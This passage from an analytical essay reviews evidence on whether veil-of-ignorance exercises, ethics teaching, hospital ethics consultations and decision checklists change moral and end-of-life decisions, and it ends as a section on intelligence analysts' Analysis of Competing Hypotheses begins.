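The researchers ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants and found similar shifts in other cases, including a real donation decision. Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) describes the choice between giving $200 to a charity that would cure two people of blindness in India and giving it to one that would cure one person in the United States. Participants behind the veil had a two in three chance of being Indian and a one in three chance of being American. They were more likely than the others to give the money to the Indian charity.

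The exercise also involves arithmetic, thinking about probabilities and imagining being someone else, and any of these might have caused the shift. To check, the researchers ran an experiment with 735 people about a self-driving car that can either kill nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The veil group had a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger. The control group did the same exercise with a 9 in 10 chance. The veil group was more willing afterwards to have cars programmed to minimize deaths.

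This control addresses arithmetic and perspective-taking well, but it addresses anchoring, the tendency to stick close to an answer one has just given, less well. A selfish person with a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger wants the car to stay on course. If both groups repeated their first answers, the veil group would still appear more willing to sacrifice the passenger. Huang and her colleagues used other controls in the series to address anchoring and concluded that it can't explain the effect.

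The veil exercise presumably works, though, because people's first answer influences their second. Students who had judged Chip's case gave almost the same answer about Tyrone, which preserved any bias in their first answer. The veil exercise uses the same tendency but starts with a question on which people can't favor themselves.

### One ventilator, two patients

In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) tested the exercise during the first wave of COVID-19 on a dilemma in which many participants had a stake. A hospital has one ventilator left and is already preparing a 65-year-old for it when a 25-year-old arrives. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80, and the other will die. Participants read that some ethicists prefer "first come, first served" because it ignores age, and that a utilitarian would save the most years of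 life.

People in the exercise group first imagined having a 50% chance of being either patient. Under "first come, first served" they would live to 80 or die at 25, an average of 52.5 years. If the younger patient got the ventilator, they would die at 65 or live to 80, an average of 72.5.

In the first study, 66% of those who had done the exercise judged it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53% of those who hadn't. In a larger replication with 1,256 people, the figures were 61% and 53%. The overall shift was modest, but it differed a lot by age. These are the replication's figures for the share who found favoring the younger patient acceptable.

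| Participant's age | Without the exercise | With the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

Without the exercise, the oldest and youngest participants were 33 percentage points apart. With it, the gap disappeared because older participants became more willing to give up a ventilator that someone like them would have received.

The result for older people rests on only 37 people aged 60 or over who did the exercise and passed the comprehension checks, half of those who tried it. Across all ages, 45% of the exercise group failed at least one of their two checks, compared with 13% of the control group, who had only one. Dropping so many more people from one group could distort the comparison, so the researchers also analyzed everyone, including those who failed. In that analysis, the share of older people in favor rose from 33% to 55%,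 still a large change and very unlikely to be chance, but an 8-point gap between the oldest and youngest remained. A hospital that wanted to use the exercise would also have to explain it better than the online survey did.

People's own ages also influenced their answers behind the veil, where age should have made no difference. In the first stage, 83% of the youngest group wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator, compared with 62% of the oldest. Support in the youngest group fell to 62% when they were asked what was morally acceptable. Many people therefore treated what they would selfishly want and what is right as separate questions, and the exercise didn't simply dictate their verdicts.

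### Is the answer built in?

The results of these exercises depend mainly on the equal odds. If someone is equally likely to be any of *n* people, an option's expected value to them is its total value to everyone divided by *n*. Dividing by *n* doesn't change which option is best, so a selfish person who maximizes expected value must choose the option with the highest total. When the only outcomes are living and dying, a person's attitude to risk makes no difference, because their chance of living is the number of survivors divided by *n*. Any selfish person who wants to live will choose the option with the most survivors. The first stage of the footbridge exercise therefore has one correct answer, the utilitarian one.

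Someone who believes in individual rights can accept all of this and still refuse to push, because the man on the footbridge has a right not to be used to stop the trolley. He hasn't consented to being pushed just because he might have taken the bet without knowing who he was. Participants can't raise this objection in the first stage, where they are supposed to consider only what they want for themselves. Whoever designs the exercise makes a judgment about what matters by deciding what participants mustn't know. The donation exercise similarly treats nationality as irrelevant, though some people think they owe more to their compatriots.

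This makes the results awkward to use as evidence for a moral theory. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings further support consequentialist approaches, which judge acts by their outcomes. But if equal odds and selfish choice together guarantee the answer with the best total, people who reach that answer have mostly shown that they followed the instructions. The shift in the second stage is more interesting because nothing forced people to bring their moral verdict into line. It shows that many people find this kind of impartiality persuasive, though a rights theorist can think they are wrong to. The ventilator paper is more careful, recommending the exercise to those who respect the veil as a standard of impartiality. In Suttie's (2019) report on the earlier experiments, *How to trick your mind into making fair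 decisions*, Greene was also cautious, calling the shift toward the greater good useful only "if we think that it's good".

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, also object that Huang and her colleagues told people to answer selfishly and gave them odds that made the utilitarian option safer, so participants may have been avoiding risk instead of thinking impartially. In their own version, participants have an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian. Swerving and staying on course each give them a 50% chance of living, so a selfish participant has no reason to prefer either. People still preferred to save the larger number, and did so more than people who had imagined only being the passenger.

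This is decent evidence that selfish gambling isn't the whole explanation, but it is less clear that the even split is fairer. The split gives the lone passenger as much weight as all the pedestrians together, so it treats the two roles equally but not the individual people. People who imagine themselves only as the passenger also have a reason to oppose swerving, and removing that reason may explain part of the difference.

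*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) contrasts Rawls's veil with that of the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi's choosers assume they have equal odds of ending up in any position, so they pick the option with the highest average. Rawls rejected that assumption and gave his choosers no odds at all. He thought they should follow a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one policy gives four people incomes of 1, 9, 9 and 9, and another gives them 5, 6, 6 and 6. Harsanyi's choosers take the first policy because its average is higher, at 7 against 5.75. Rawls's take the second because its poorest member gets 5 instead of 1.

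The veil of ignorance can make people less likely to maximize total benefit when they could help the worst-off first instead. In five DeepMind studies, published as *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), participants chose which of these two principles an AI system should follow. In all five, participants who didn't know their own position were more likely to put the worst-off first than those who did, according to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023). They were also more likely to endorse their choice when they looked back on it.

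The effect of reasoning behind a "veil of ignorance" depends heavily on the odds and the available options, and perhaps also on the order in which people receive information. Bruno and his colleagues found signs of this order effect when they gave people several versions of the exercise in turn. Sensitivity to order is a weakness in a procedure meant to protect people from irrelevant influences.

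In the ventilator case, the exercise arguably improved verdicts in one respect. It greatly reduced the influence of the age of the person judging the policy, which few people would say affects how fair the policy is. But agreement between old and young doesn't show that they chose the right policy. A lecture that convinced everyone to treat patients strictly in order of arrival would also have closed the gap, by bringing the young down to 33%.

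Maximin, a quite different idea of fairness, also favors the younger patient if one counts whole lives, since dying at 65 is better than dying at 25. This gives the verdict some independent support. Maximin gives no answer in the footbridge case, because the worst outcome is death whatever the decision-maker does.

### What students bought after a class on meat

Apart from the donation, Huang and her colleagues' cases were hypothetical, and people can approve of a sacrifice on a questionnaire without making one. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) reviews evidence on whether ethics teaching affects what people do. Schwitzgebel found two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies of student donations that he could reanalyze. Together they suggested no overall effect, though he thought there was too little research to draw a conclusion.

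He later ran a better test with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who is well known for his philosophical arguments against eating meat (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Students read a philosophy article on their topic, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. The charity group was the control because its members had also discussed an ethical question, but one unrelated to eating meat.

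After a single class session on the ethics of eating meat, the share of students' purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, a drop of roughly one meat purchase in seven. Among students who studied charity instead, the share stayed at 52%. In the meat group, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports that the researchers saw no sign of meat-eating going back up in the two months they monitored. The receipts don't cover what students ate off campus. The researchers also gave out food vouchers as a second measure, but students redeemed too few to reveal any effect.

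A follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), found much the same thing. The same three researchers had 730 students read James Rachels's "Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" and discuss it in small groups. Half also watched an advocacy video with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no detectable difference between those who saw the video and those who didn't. Among 113 students whose receipts the researchers could obtain, meat fell from 51% to 42% of purchases over $4.99, while it held steady among 226 students who hadn't had the lesson. This comparison is weaker than the first study's because the researchers didn't assign which students had the lesson. But the drop is about the same size as in the first study, and a separate study by Jalil and colleagues (2020) also found that students bought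 less meat after studying meat ethics.

Most of these students presumably liked meat and could easily have found reasons to keep eating it. If moral reasoning only defended what people already wanted, the lesson should have given them better justifications for eating meat without changing what they ate for lunch.

Schwitzgebel and his colleagues say it remains unclear which aspect of the teaching influenced the students' behavior. The follow-up suggests that opinions can shift without the footage, but it can't separate the effect of the argument from that of the discussion. Rachels's reasoning may have persuaded some students, while others may have felt differently about factory farming after noticing that their classmates disapproved of it. Haidt's model allows for that kind of social influence, so the experiments are stronger evidence against the idea that moral discussion has no effect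 than against his model.

A fall in meat purchases also doesn't count as an improvement by itself. Singer would think it was one, but a student who believes that eating animals is fine would say the class had talked people into a mistake. Comparing the students' conduct with their stated opinions doesn't settle this, because the class changed both. It would be more useful to compare their conduct with the views they held before the class. Rachels's argument relies on the premise that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, which most people accept before they take a philosophy class. If students already believed that and learned how factory farms treat animals, buying less meat brought their conduct closer to their own principles. The experiments didn't test this directly.

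They also did not test whether students would have followed a bad argument just as readily. Researchers could find out by assigning some class sections a skilled defense of meat-eating and others a defense with an obvious flaw. If meat purchases rose equally in both groups, students would seem to be going along with whatever the teacher assigned. If purchases rose only after the better argument, that would suggest the students were judging what they read.

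### Why a list of principles does less

A 65-year-old doctor might work through the four principles to decide whether an older or a younger patient gets the ventilator. In favor of the older patient, she can cite justice, because that patient arrived first, and non-maleficence, because nurses are already preparing that patient for the ventilator and she would be taking it away. A 25-year-old colleague can cite beneficence, because the younger patient stands to gain 55 years. Both can apply the principles honestly and keep the verdict they started with. In the veil exercise, the doctor first has to answer a question without knowing which answer would benefit her. She may still choose the older patient, but then she has to reconcile that choice with what she has just said she would want.

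The meat lesson left students free to reach their own conclusions, but it gave many of them an argument they hadn't considered and, in some cases, facts about farming they hadn't known. By contrast, someone who reads the word "beneficence" on a checklist learns nothing new about the patient.

A procedure that leaves people less room to reach the conclusion they prefer also makes the result depend more on whoever designed it. An ethics committee can limit this by trying more than one version. It could work through the ventilator case with equal odds, then with Rawls's rule, and then ask someone who believes in first come, first served to write the strongest argument against the result. If the committee still reaches the same verdict, it has at least shown that the verdict didn't depend entirely on one choice of odds.

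## Ethics support and checklists in hospital end-of-life decisions

Many hospitals have people whose job is to help with disputes like the one over the last ventilator. In clinical ethics consultation, a consultant, team or committee takes up the ethical problem in one patient's case and often makes a recommendation. In moral case deliberation, health professionals meet to discuss a moral question from their own work, using a set method of conversation. Haan, van Gurp and colleagues (2018) explain in *Impact of moral case deliberation in healthcare settings* that a facilitator runs the meeting but doesn't advise, and that the aim is more to reflect than to settle the case. *Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, a review by the medical evidence organization Cochrane, lists four steps that ethics support for individual cases generally includes: describing the case, defining the conflict,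 discussing the values at stake and recommending a solution.

Researchers can judge ethics support by decision outcomes, such as what treatment the patient received, or by satisfaction outcomes, such as whether the family found the consultant helpful. High satisfaction does not show that the support changed a decision, because a family may be grateful that somebody explained the options and still choose what they would have chosen anyway. Surveys of staff distress, or of how freely staff can talk about ethics at work, have the same limitation because they record attitudes rather than decisions.

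### Consultations when people disagree about treatment

Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues (2003) ran the largest trial of ethics consultation, with 551 intensive-care patients in seven US hospitals. Nurses looked for patients whose treatment had caused, or was about to cause, a conflict over values. Nanavaty (2003) describes the eligible conflicts in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*. Most were disagreements, among the staff or between staff and family, over whether to continue aggressive treatment or switch to comfort care. Sometimes a staff member thought the treatment was futile, and sometimes relatives couldn't agree on who should speak for the patient. The researchers randomly assigned 278 patients to be offered a consultation and 273 to usual care.

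According to AHRQ, the US health research agency that funded the trial, the consultants had to address the medical facts, the patient's known or inferred values and preferences, quality of life, and anything else about the situation that mattered. They explained the issues in plain terms, using hospital policy, published ethical statements and the law. They helped people carry out the decisions they agreed on and looked for ways to resolve disagreements. Skilled consultants were applying a loose framework, and the trial can't show how much of any effect came from the list of topics.

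Schneiderman and his colleagues focused on patients who died before leaving the hospital.

| Average days, among patients who died | Consultation offered | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| In intensive care | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| On a ventilator | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| On artificial nutrition or hydration | 7.4 | 8.4 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. In the consultation group, 63% of patients died, compared with 58% under usual care, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

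Many patients didn't get what the researchers had assigned them. Only 211 of the 278 patients in the consultation group had a consultation, and 77 of the 273 in the other group had one too, because any member of the care team could ask for it. Nanavaty thinks this makes it hard to tell whether consultations caused the differences. That seems too pessimistic, because the researchers compared the groups as originally assigned, and such mixing normally shrinks a real effect instead of creating a false one. But it would also shrink any real effect on deaths.

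### The problem with counting only the dead

Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but not necessarily the patients who died in each group, because a consultation can affect who dies. For example, a patient might have left the hospital alive but badly disabled after two months. If a consultant helps her family decide to stop the ventilator on the second day, she dies after a very short stay, which lowers the consultation group's average stay. A similar patient under usual care survives, so the analysis leaves her out.

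The additional deaths in the consultation group could explain at most a third of the fall in average stay among patients who died. Out of every 100 patients, about 58 died under usual care, after an average of 11.6 days, and about 63 died in the consultation group. If consultations did not change the stays of the first 58 and caused five extra deaths at zero days, the average stay would be 58 × 11.6 ÷ 63, or about 10.7 days. That is a fall of 0.9 days, compared with an actual fall of about 3.

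The true effect on deaths might have been larger than five in a hundred, though. The Cochrane reviewers' confidence interval extends to a relative increase of 24%, and that many extra deaths could explain about three quarters of the shorter stays. Both calculations assume that consultations didn't also save anyone. Consultations probably did shorten some patients' treatment, but nobody can tell by how much from these averages. Comparing days of treatment across all 551 patients, including survivors, would have avoided this problem.

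The shorter stays are also hard to interpret. Schneiderman and his colleagues described the treatment these patients received before death as probably "nonbeneficial". *Ethics consultations can reduce nonbeneficial treatments and costs among dying patients*, a summary of their work, says consultations can shift the focus from futile efforts to prolong life toward a comfortable and dignified death. But doctors often can't tell in advance who will die, and a treatment that failed may still have been worth trying. *Ethical case interventions for adult patients* also objects that some of this treatment probably matched what the patients wanted. Nanavaty recalls a young woman's mother who accepted that her daughter was dying but asked, "What is the hurry to withdraw care?"

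Fewer days on a ventilator means that decisions changed, but whether they improved depends on the patient. Three fewer days is a clear gain for a patient who had told her family she never wanted to be kept alive by machines, but it could be a terrible loss for one waiting for his son to fly in. The same is true of the number of deaths, since patients sometimes ask to die sooner without intensive care. Schneiderman's team didn't compare the treatment with patients' recorded wishes, so the averages include both kinds of patient.

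### Consultations before anyone disagrees

Schneiderman later worked on a trial that aimed to address conflicts early. Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013), in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, studied 384 patients who had spent at least five days in one hospital's intensive-care unit. An ethicist visited patients in the intervention group whether or not anyone had reported a problem. The ethicist followed nine steps, which began with meeting the patient and family and assessing the patient's condition, preferences and ability to decide. The ethicist then asked about values, considered circumstances such as religion and culture, and judged whether an ethical problem existed or was likely to arise. If so, the ethicist gave advice and support, and could call a formal committee meeting if the conflict escalated.

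Among the patients who died, the median stay in intensive care was the same in both groups, and the differences in hospital stay, ventilation and cost were small enough to be due to chance. More patients died in the intervention group (32% against 25%), but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

The Cochrane reviewers suggest that the two trials may have had different results because Schneiderman's consultants intervened only when someone had noticed a conflict. An ethicist who visits a family that already agrees with the doctors has little to change. This explanation is plausible, but only 108 patients died in Andereck's trial, which could also be too few to detect an effect as large as Schneiderman's.

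The review found only four randomized trials, with 1,165 patients in total. In the pooled data, the risk of death was 10% higher with ethics support (confidence interval 1% lower to 23% higher). This isn't good evidence of harm, but it also doesn't justify saying that consultations leave mortality unchanged.

The fourth trial, by Chen and colleagues in Taiwan, had 62 patients and measured whether people reached a consensus about the patient's care. The review gives consensus rates of 85% with a consultation and 76% without, which are inconsistent with its risk ratio of 0.20, calculated by comparing 5 of 33 patients with 22 of 29. Consensus was slightly more common with a consultation if the 22 are patients whose care was agreed on, and far more common if they are patients whose care was not. Neither result would show that consultations improved decisions, because people can reach a consensus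 on the wrong decision.

### A checklist for the question of resuscitation

It's often unclear whose decision changed in the intensive-care trials. Resuscitation is simpler, because doctors can directly ask patients who are still well enough to answer. When patients enter the hospital, they choose a "code status" that tells staff whether to attempt resuscitation if their heart stops. A patient who doesn't want it has a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order.

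Becker, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions*, randomly assigned 206 resident doctors in six Swiss teaching hospitals to one of two ways of discussing resuscitation with their 2,663 patients. The researchers excluded patients for whom resuscitation was almost certain to fail, because they wanted cases in which either choice was reasonable.

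Doctors in the intervention group used a checklist called CLEAR, whose steps were to engage with the patient, inform them, explore their preferences, record the decision and review any advance directive. They also had a decision aid with pictures of a patient being resuscitated and a patient on a ventilator, and a graph of realistic outcomes. In a one-hour workshop, they learned to use these tools with a simulated patient. An instructor then went with them to at least three real conversations and gave feedback. The other doctors attended a workshop of the same length on general communication skills.

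| Result | Checklist group | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Chose do-not-resuscitate | 50.0% | 37.2% |
| Wanted a ventilator if they got worse | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Uncertainty about the decision (0–100) | 14.4 | 21.8 |
| Knowledge about resuscitation (0–6) | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Felt involved in the decision (0–100) | 76.6 | 58.6 |
| Felt under pressure (0–10) | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The extra DNR orders amount to about one patient in eight, a big change given that doctors were going to have the conversation anyway. This is the clearest change in decisions in any of these hospital trials.

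It is unclear how much of the effect came from the checklist, because Becker and his colleagues tested the checklist, the teaching, the decision aid and the coaching as one package. The package also gave patients information that could by itself change their minds. The researchers report that fewer than 20% of people who have a cardiac arrest in a hospital survive to go home, and that 40% of survivors have substantial neurological damage. Patients often expect much better odds, so someone who learns these figures may decide against resuscitation without anyone exploring her preferences.

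The researchers didn't record in detail what doctors and patients talked about, so they can't say which part of the package mattered. A trial could test this by giving some doctors the checklist, some the information about outcomes, some both and some neither. If the information alone produced most of the extra DNR orders, hospitals could hand out a leaflet, and the original study would have little to do with structured ethical frameworks. If the checklist added something beyond the information, that would be evidence that guiding the conversation through fixed steps is worthwhile.

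### Were the surer patients choosing better?

The patients in the checklist group were less uncertain, but this doesn't show that they made better choices, because people can be confident about a bad decision. A doctor who falsely told every patient that nobody survives resuscitation would probably make them much less uncertain.

The improvement in knowledge is better evidence because the questions had right answers that didn't depend on the checklist, and patients in the checklist group knew more of them. If a patient wants resuscitation only because she thinks it usually works, correcting that belief should bring her choice closer to what she cares about. Still, the researchers didn't show that the patients who learned the most were the ones who chose differently. Pictures of resuscitation and ventilators may frighten people as well as inform them, and the experiments on "saved" and "die"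 showed how much presentation can affect choices when the facts stay the same.

Patients in the checklist group also felt slightly more pressure, though the average was very low in both groups. The researchers didn't ask whether anyone later regretted their decision. A more direct test would ask patients before the conversation how they would feel about surviving with serious brain damage, and how small a chance of recovery they would still want to take. If the checklist helped, patients who used it should make choices that match their own earlier answers more often than patients who had the ordinary conversation.

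Bissmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2026), in *Does Checklist-Guided Shared Decision Making Have a Sustained Effect*, checked the records of 1,340 surviving patients an average of 3.2 years later. By then, 36.1% of the checklist group had a DNR order, compared with 29.8% of the usual-care group. The gain in knowledge had disappeared, with both groups scoring an average of 2.5 out of 6, and only about a third of the interviewed patients remembered the original conversation.

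More patients in the checklist group had gone back to wanting resuscitation (9.2% against 5.1%), largely because more of them had started with a DNR order. The reported changes imply that about 296 of the 696 checklist patients in the follow-up had one at the start, compared with 177 of the 644 others. Around 22% of those in the checklist group dropped it, against 19% in the other group. Choices made with the checklist were therefore about as stable as those made without it, and there is little sign that it talked patients into choices they later rejected.

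By the same calculation, the gap between the groups shrank from about 15 percentage points to 6. Even the 6-point gap may overstate how well the effect lasted, since more than a third of the patients had not been readmitted and presumably had no new hospital conversation in which to change their minds. Bissmann and colleagues did not assess whether the choices were right for the patients or whether doctors had followed those choices.

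### Coaching doctors in Ghent

A checklist can't do much if the doctor never starts the conversation. Researchers in the CODE trial at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium tried to change how doctors lead their teams. They expected that doctors who understood their own anxiety and guilt about dying patients would let nurses and colleagues speak more openly. This would improve the "ethical climate", which would in turn lead to more timely decisions to limit treatment.

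In *Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalized patients*, Benoit, De Pauw and colleagues (2024) tested coaching in ten departments. The departments began a four-month coaching period at different, randomly chosen times, and those that hadn't yet started served as the comparison. Doctors attended a session on ethical decision-making, a coach watched their team meetings and gave feedback, and a psychologist offered each doctor at least eight individual sessions. Only 50 of the 93 doctors took up the individual coaching, and they attended about four sessions on average.

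The main analysis was supposed to cover patients whom at least two doctors or nurses had flagged as getting excessive treatment. The researchers needed 605 such patients but got only 83, because staff flagged very few people. Among nurses, 75% said their attention to the study had faded, 44% mentioned a fear of blaming doctors, and 43% doubted that a flag would change anything for the patient. These answers reveal a lot about the climate that the coaching was meant to improve.

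Of the flagged patients, 11 of 37 in the coaching group got a written order not to intubate or resuscitate, compared with 9 of 46 in the control group. The researchers report an odds ratio of 4.24, meaning that the odds of an order were about four times as high with coaching, and a 95% confidence interval of 4.21 to 4.27. That interval can't be right, because measuring an effect so precisely would normally take around a million patients. A direct calculation from the patient counts gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, with an interval from roughly 0.6 to 4.8. The researchers' adjusted analysis gives an interval of 0.54 to 25.5, which is much more believable for a sample of 83 patients. The narrow interval probably comes from a fault in the statistical model, and the p-value reported with it (below .001) deserves no weight.

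Because so few patients were flagged, Benoit and colleagues then analyzed all 6,614 first-time patients who had no written order at the start. They found orders for 3.4% of patients in the coaching group and 1.9% in the control group. This result is more convincing, with an adjusted odds ratio of 2.0 and an interval of 1.3 to 3.0. But this analysis was post hoc, meaning the researchers chose it after seeing that the planned one had failed.

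Another concern is that some of the increase might have happened without the coaching. Departments moved from the control group to the coaching group as the year went on, so coached patients tended to come later. The hospital publicized the study throughout, and about 35% of staff said that meetings about end-of-life care had become more common. The researchers list adjustments for department and for patients' age, sex and illnesses, but not for date.

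It is also unclear whether the extra orders were good for patients. Belgian law requires consent from the patient or a representative, which gives some protection against doctors imposing their own views. One-year mortality in the full group was about the same with coaching (14.5%) as without (15.1%), so there is no sign that doctors gave up on people too early. Among the flagged patients, the survival analysis suggested a higher risk of death with coaching, but that result comes from the same 83 people. The researchers acknowledge that a written order is only an indirect measure of whether care fits the patient's goals.

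The average ethical climate score hardly changed, going from 0.45 before the study to 0.47 after it. The researchers had hoped for an increase of 2.8 points. Staff reported more ethical awareness but less mutual respect within their teams. If the coaching did increase written orders, it didn't do so in the way the researchers had predicted. It may just have given doctors the confidence to raise the subject.

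Piers, Dillen and colleagues (2025) surveyed the 50 coached doctors for a companion study, and the 35 who replied rated the coaching 8.69 out of 10 on average. Most (83%) said it had improved their skills in making end-of-life decisions. Nurses were less happy, which a survey of doctors alone would have missed. They described their frustration when they flagged a patient and nothing happened, and Piers and colleagues concluded that the coaching hadn't closed the gap between doctors and nurses.

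### Five steps on Swedish hospital wards

A trial in Sweden tested something much closer to a framework in the strict sense. Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund (2025), in *Effects of ethics communication in health care*, studied the "one to five method", a form of moral case deliberation. Staff pick a difficult situation from their ward and then go through five steps:

1. They tell the story of what happened.
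2. They talk about the emotions involved.
3. They state the problem as a conflict of values.
4. They look at it from different perspectives.
5. They choose possible actions and give arguments for them.

The method draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can reach a shared understanding if everyone takes part as an equal and speaks sincerely. The researchers randomly assigned five wards at one university hospital to hold an hour-long session every month for six months, and four wards to hold none.

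They measured moral distress, which is the frustration and guilt that staff feel when something prevents them from giving the care they think is right. After six months, the groups did not differ. Distress was low at the start, at about 65 to 72 on a scale that goes up to 432, so there wasn't much room for improvement.

The ethical climate appeared to improve on the wards with sessions, where scores on a 60-point scale rose from 41.0 to 43.9, while scores on the other wards fell from 39.2 to 36.8. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = .036), but neither group's change over time was, and the wards with sessions had started slightly ahead. Only 58 people answered all three surveys, fewer than the 70 the researchers had calculated they needed. With just nine wards, a popular new manager on one of them could produce a gap of this size. Whole wards were assigned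 together, but Brännström and colleagues compared individual staff members and described no correction for this. Omitting that correction tends to make results look more certain than they are.

The researchers didn't measure decisions, even though the last step of the method is to choose what to do. They could have asked staff to write down their preferred action before and after the session, which would have shown how often the five steps changed anyone's mind. If people nearly always left with the answer they brought, but with better arguments for it, the method would be producing the rationalization that sceptics expect.

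Improving the climate on a ward may still be worth an hour a month. Staff who can speak openly might catch mistakes earlier or stay in their jobs longer. Researchers could test both possibilities by counting safety reports and resignations.

### When the record says that values guided the decision

*The use of bioethical decision-making framework in the ICU* (Dantas, Lipi and colleagues, 2026) does look at decisions, but without a comparison group. The study reviewed the records of 40 intensive-care patients in a public hospital in São Paulo, Brazil, none of whom could make decisions for themselves. A doctor trained in bioethics held structured meetings with the families of 23 of them to find out what each patient valued, and used the answers to set the goals of treatment.

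Doctors withheld or withdrew some life-sustaining treatment for 22 of the 40 patients. The researchers classed 17 of these decisions as based on the patient's values. Those 17 patients were 42.5% of all the patients and 73.9% of those whose families had a meeting. The researchers describe this as a high rate of decisions aligned with patients' values.

The researchers counted a change in treatment as based on values if the record of the family meeting mentioned the patient's values alongside it, and the figures depend heavily on this definition. Because the framework required doctors to establish those values before changing treatment, a high score shows mainly that they filled in the record as required. It doesn't show what drove the decision. A doctor who had already privately concluded that treatment should stop could hold the same meeting, hear the family say that their father was an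 independent man, and record "autonomy" as one of his values.

Autonomy was the most common value, recorded for 15 of the 20 patients with any value on record. It can support different treatment decisions. A man who prizes his independence might refuse a ventilator because he dreads ending up in a nursing home, or accept a month on one for a chance to walk again. Without knowing what the family said, a reader of the record can't tell whether the value was a reason for the decision or was only mentioned alongside it.

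Dantas and colleagues set out to describe how often these decisions happen, and a case series can do that. To find out whether the meetings changed anything, a hospital could have one person ask the family about the patient's values before any discussion of prognosis, then show the answers to the treating doctor in only half the cases. Decisions should fit the patient's values better in those cases. If they fit equally well in both halves, the doctors are either learning the patients' values some other way or deciding without them.

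### What researchers usually measure

Most research on ethics support doesn't examine decisions, so it can't answer questions like these. *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) sorted the outcomes in 48 studies into five types. The most common type was quality, including satisfaction and perceived usefulness, which appeared in 31 studies. Process outcomes, such as helping people reach a consensus, appeared in 23, and clinical outcomes in 19. Few studies used validated measures. Haan and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of moral case deliberation and found that professionals often reported feeling relieved, more confident and better able to understand their colleagues. Evidence of any effect on patient care was limited and came mostly from the professionals' own accounts.

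The randomized trials are better, but by less than one would hope. The four trials in the Cochrane review used 41 different outcomes between them. None directly measured the four outcomes that the reviewers considered most important: uncertainty about the decision, moral distress, patients' involvement and quality of life.

Satisfaction is a popular measure partly because it's easy to collect, and the results are usually favorable. In Schneiderman's trial, 87% of the staff, patients and relatives who gave their views said that the consultations had helped, but only people who had been through a consultation could answer, so there was no comparison group for this figure. Andereck's trial asked both groups about the patient's care in general. Among patients and relatives, 75% of those in the ethics support group were satisfied, compared with 84% in the group without it. Among doctors and nurses,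 the figures were 86% with ethics support and 81% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the Cochrane reviewers raise the possibility that a service run by the hospital may be better at pleasing the hospital's staff than its patients.

A hospital that relies on doctors' satisfaction ratings can also miss a large effect. In the Swiss trial, doctors with the checklist rated their conversations 7.7 out of 10 and doctors without it rated theirs 7.6, but their patients' decisions differed by almost 13 percentage points.

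Researchers could measure the outcomes of ethics consultation better by using an existing method. *Ethical case interventions for adult patients* cites studies of advance care planning, in which people record their wishes before a crisis, that checked whether patients' wishes had been followed at the end of life. A trial of ethics consultation could enroll patients who already have an advance directive, hide its contents from the outcome assessors until the treatment is recorded, and then count how often the treatment matched the directive. Recorded wishes are an imperfect standard, but such a trial would count an extra week on a ventilator as a success for a patient who had asked for it and as a failure for one who had refused it.

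## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses in intelligence work

Hospital researchers rarely know which decision was right, so they can more easily show that a framework changed decisions than that it improved them, but researchers who study intelligence analysts can set problems with a known answer. Intelligence agencies teach analysts structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to make reasoning explicit and reduce bias. In one of the best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), an analyst uses a matrix to rate how well each piece of evidence fits each of several hypotheses, then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

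ACH is for questions of fact, such as whether a country is developing a nuclear weapon. But Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who designed it, shared a worry with sceptics of ethical frameworks. He thought analysts often settled on a conclusion too early and then defended it. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes and discount evidence against it. If ACH can't prevent this bias when the answer is known, there is less reason to expect a list of principles to prevent it on ethical questions, where nobody can check the answer. Good results for ACH would be harder to apply to ethical frameworks, because getting the facts right is only part of an ethical decision.

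### How ACH became standard

Heuer described ACH in a 1999 book, and for some years its use was optional. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques, and Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms. The United States had justified the invasion partly by weapons programs that turned out not to exist. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that significant evidence for the invasion came from an informant code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of working on Iraqi biological weapons. Many people blamed confirmation bias for the intelligence failure.

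The US government's 2009 guide for analysts calls ACH highly effective when there is a lot of data to absorb, but cites no evidence for this. That same year, Heuer himself pointed out that no part of the US intelligence community had the authority or resources to test the techniques systematically.

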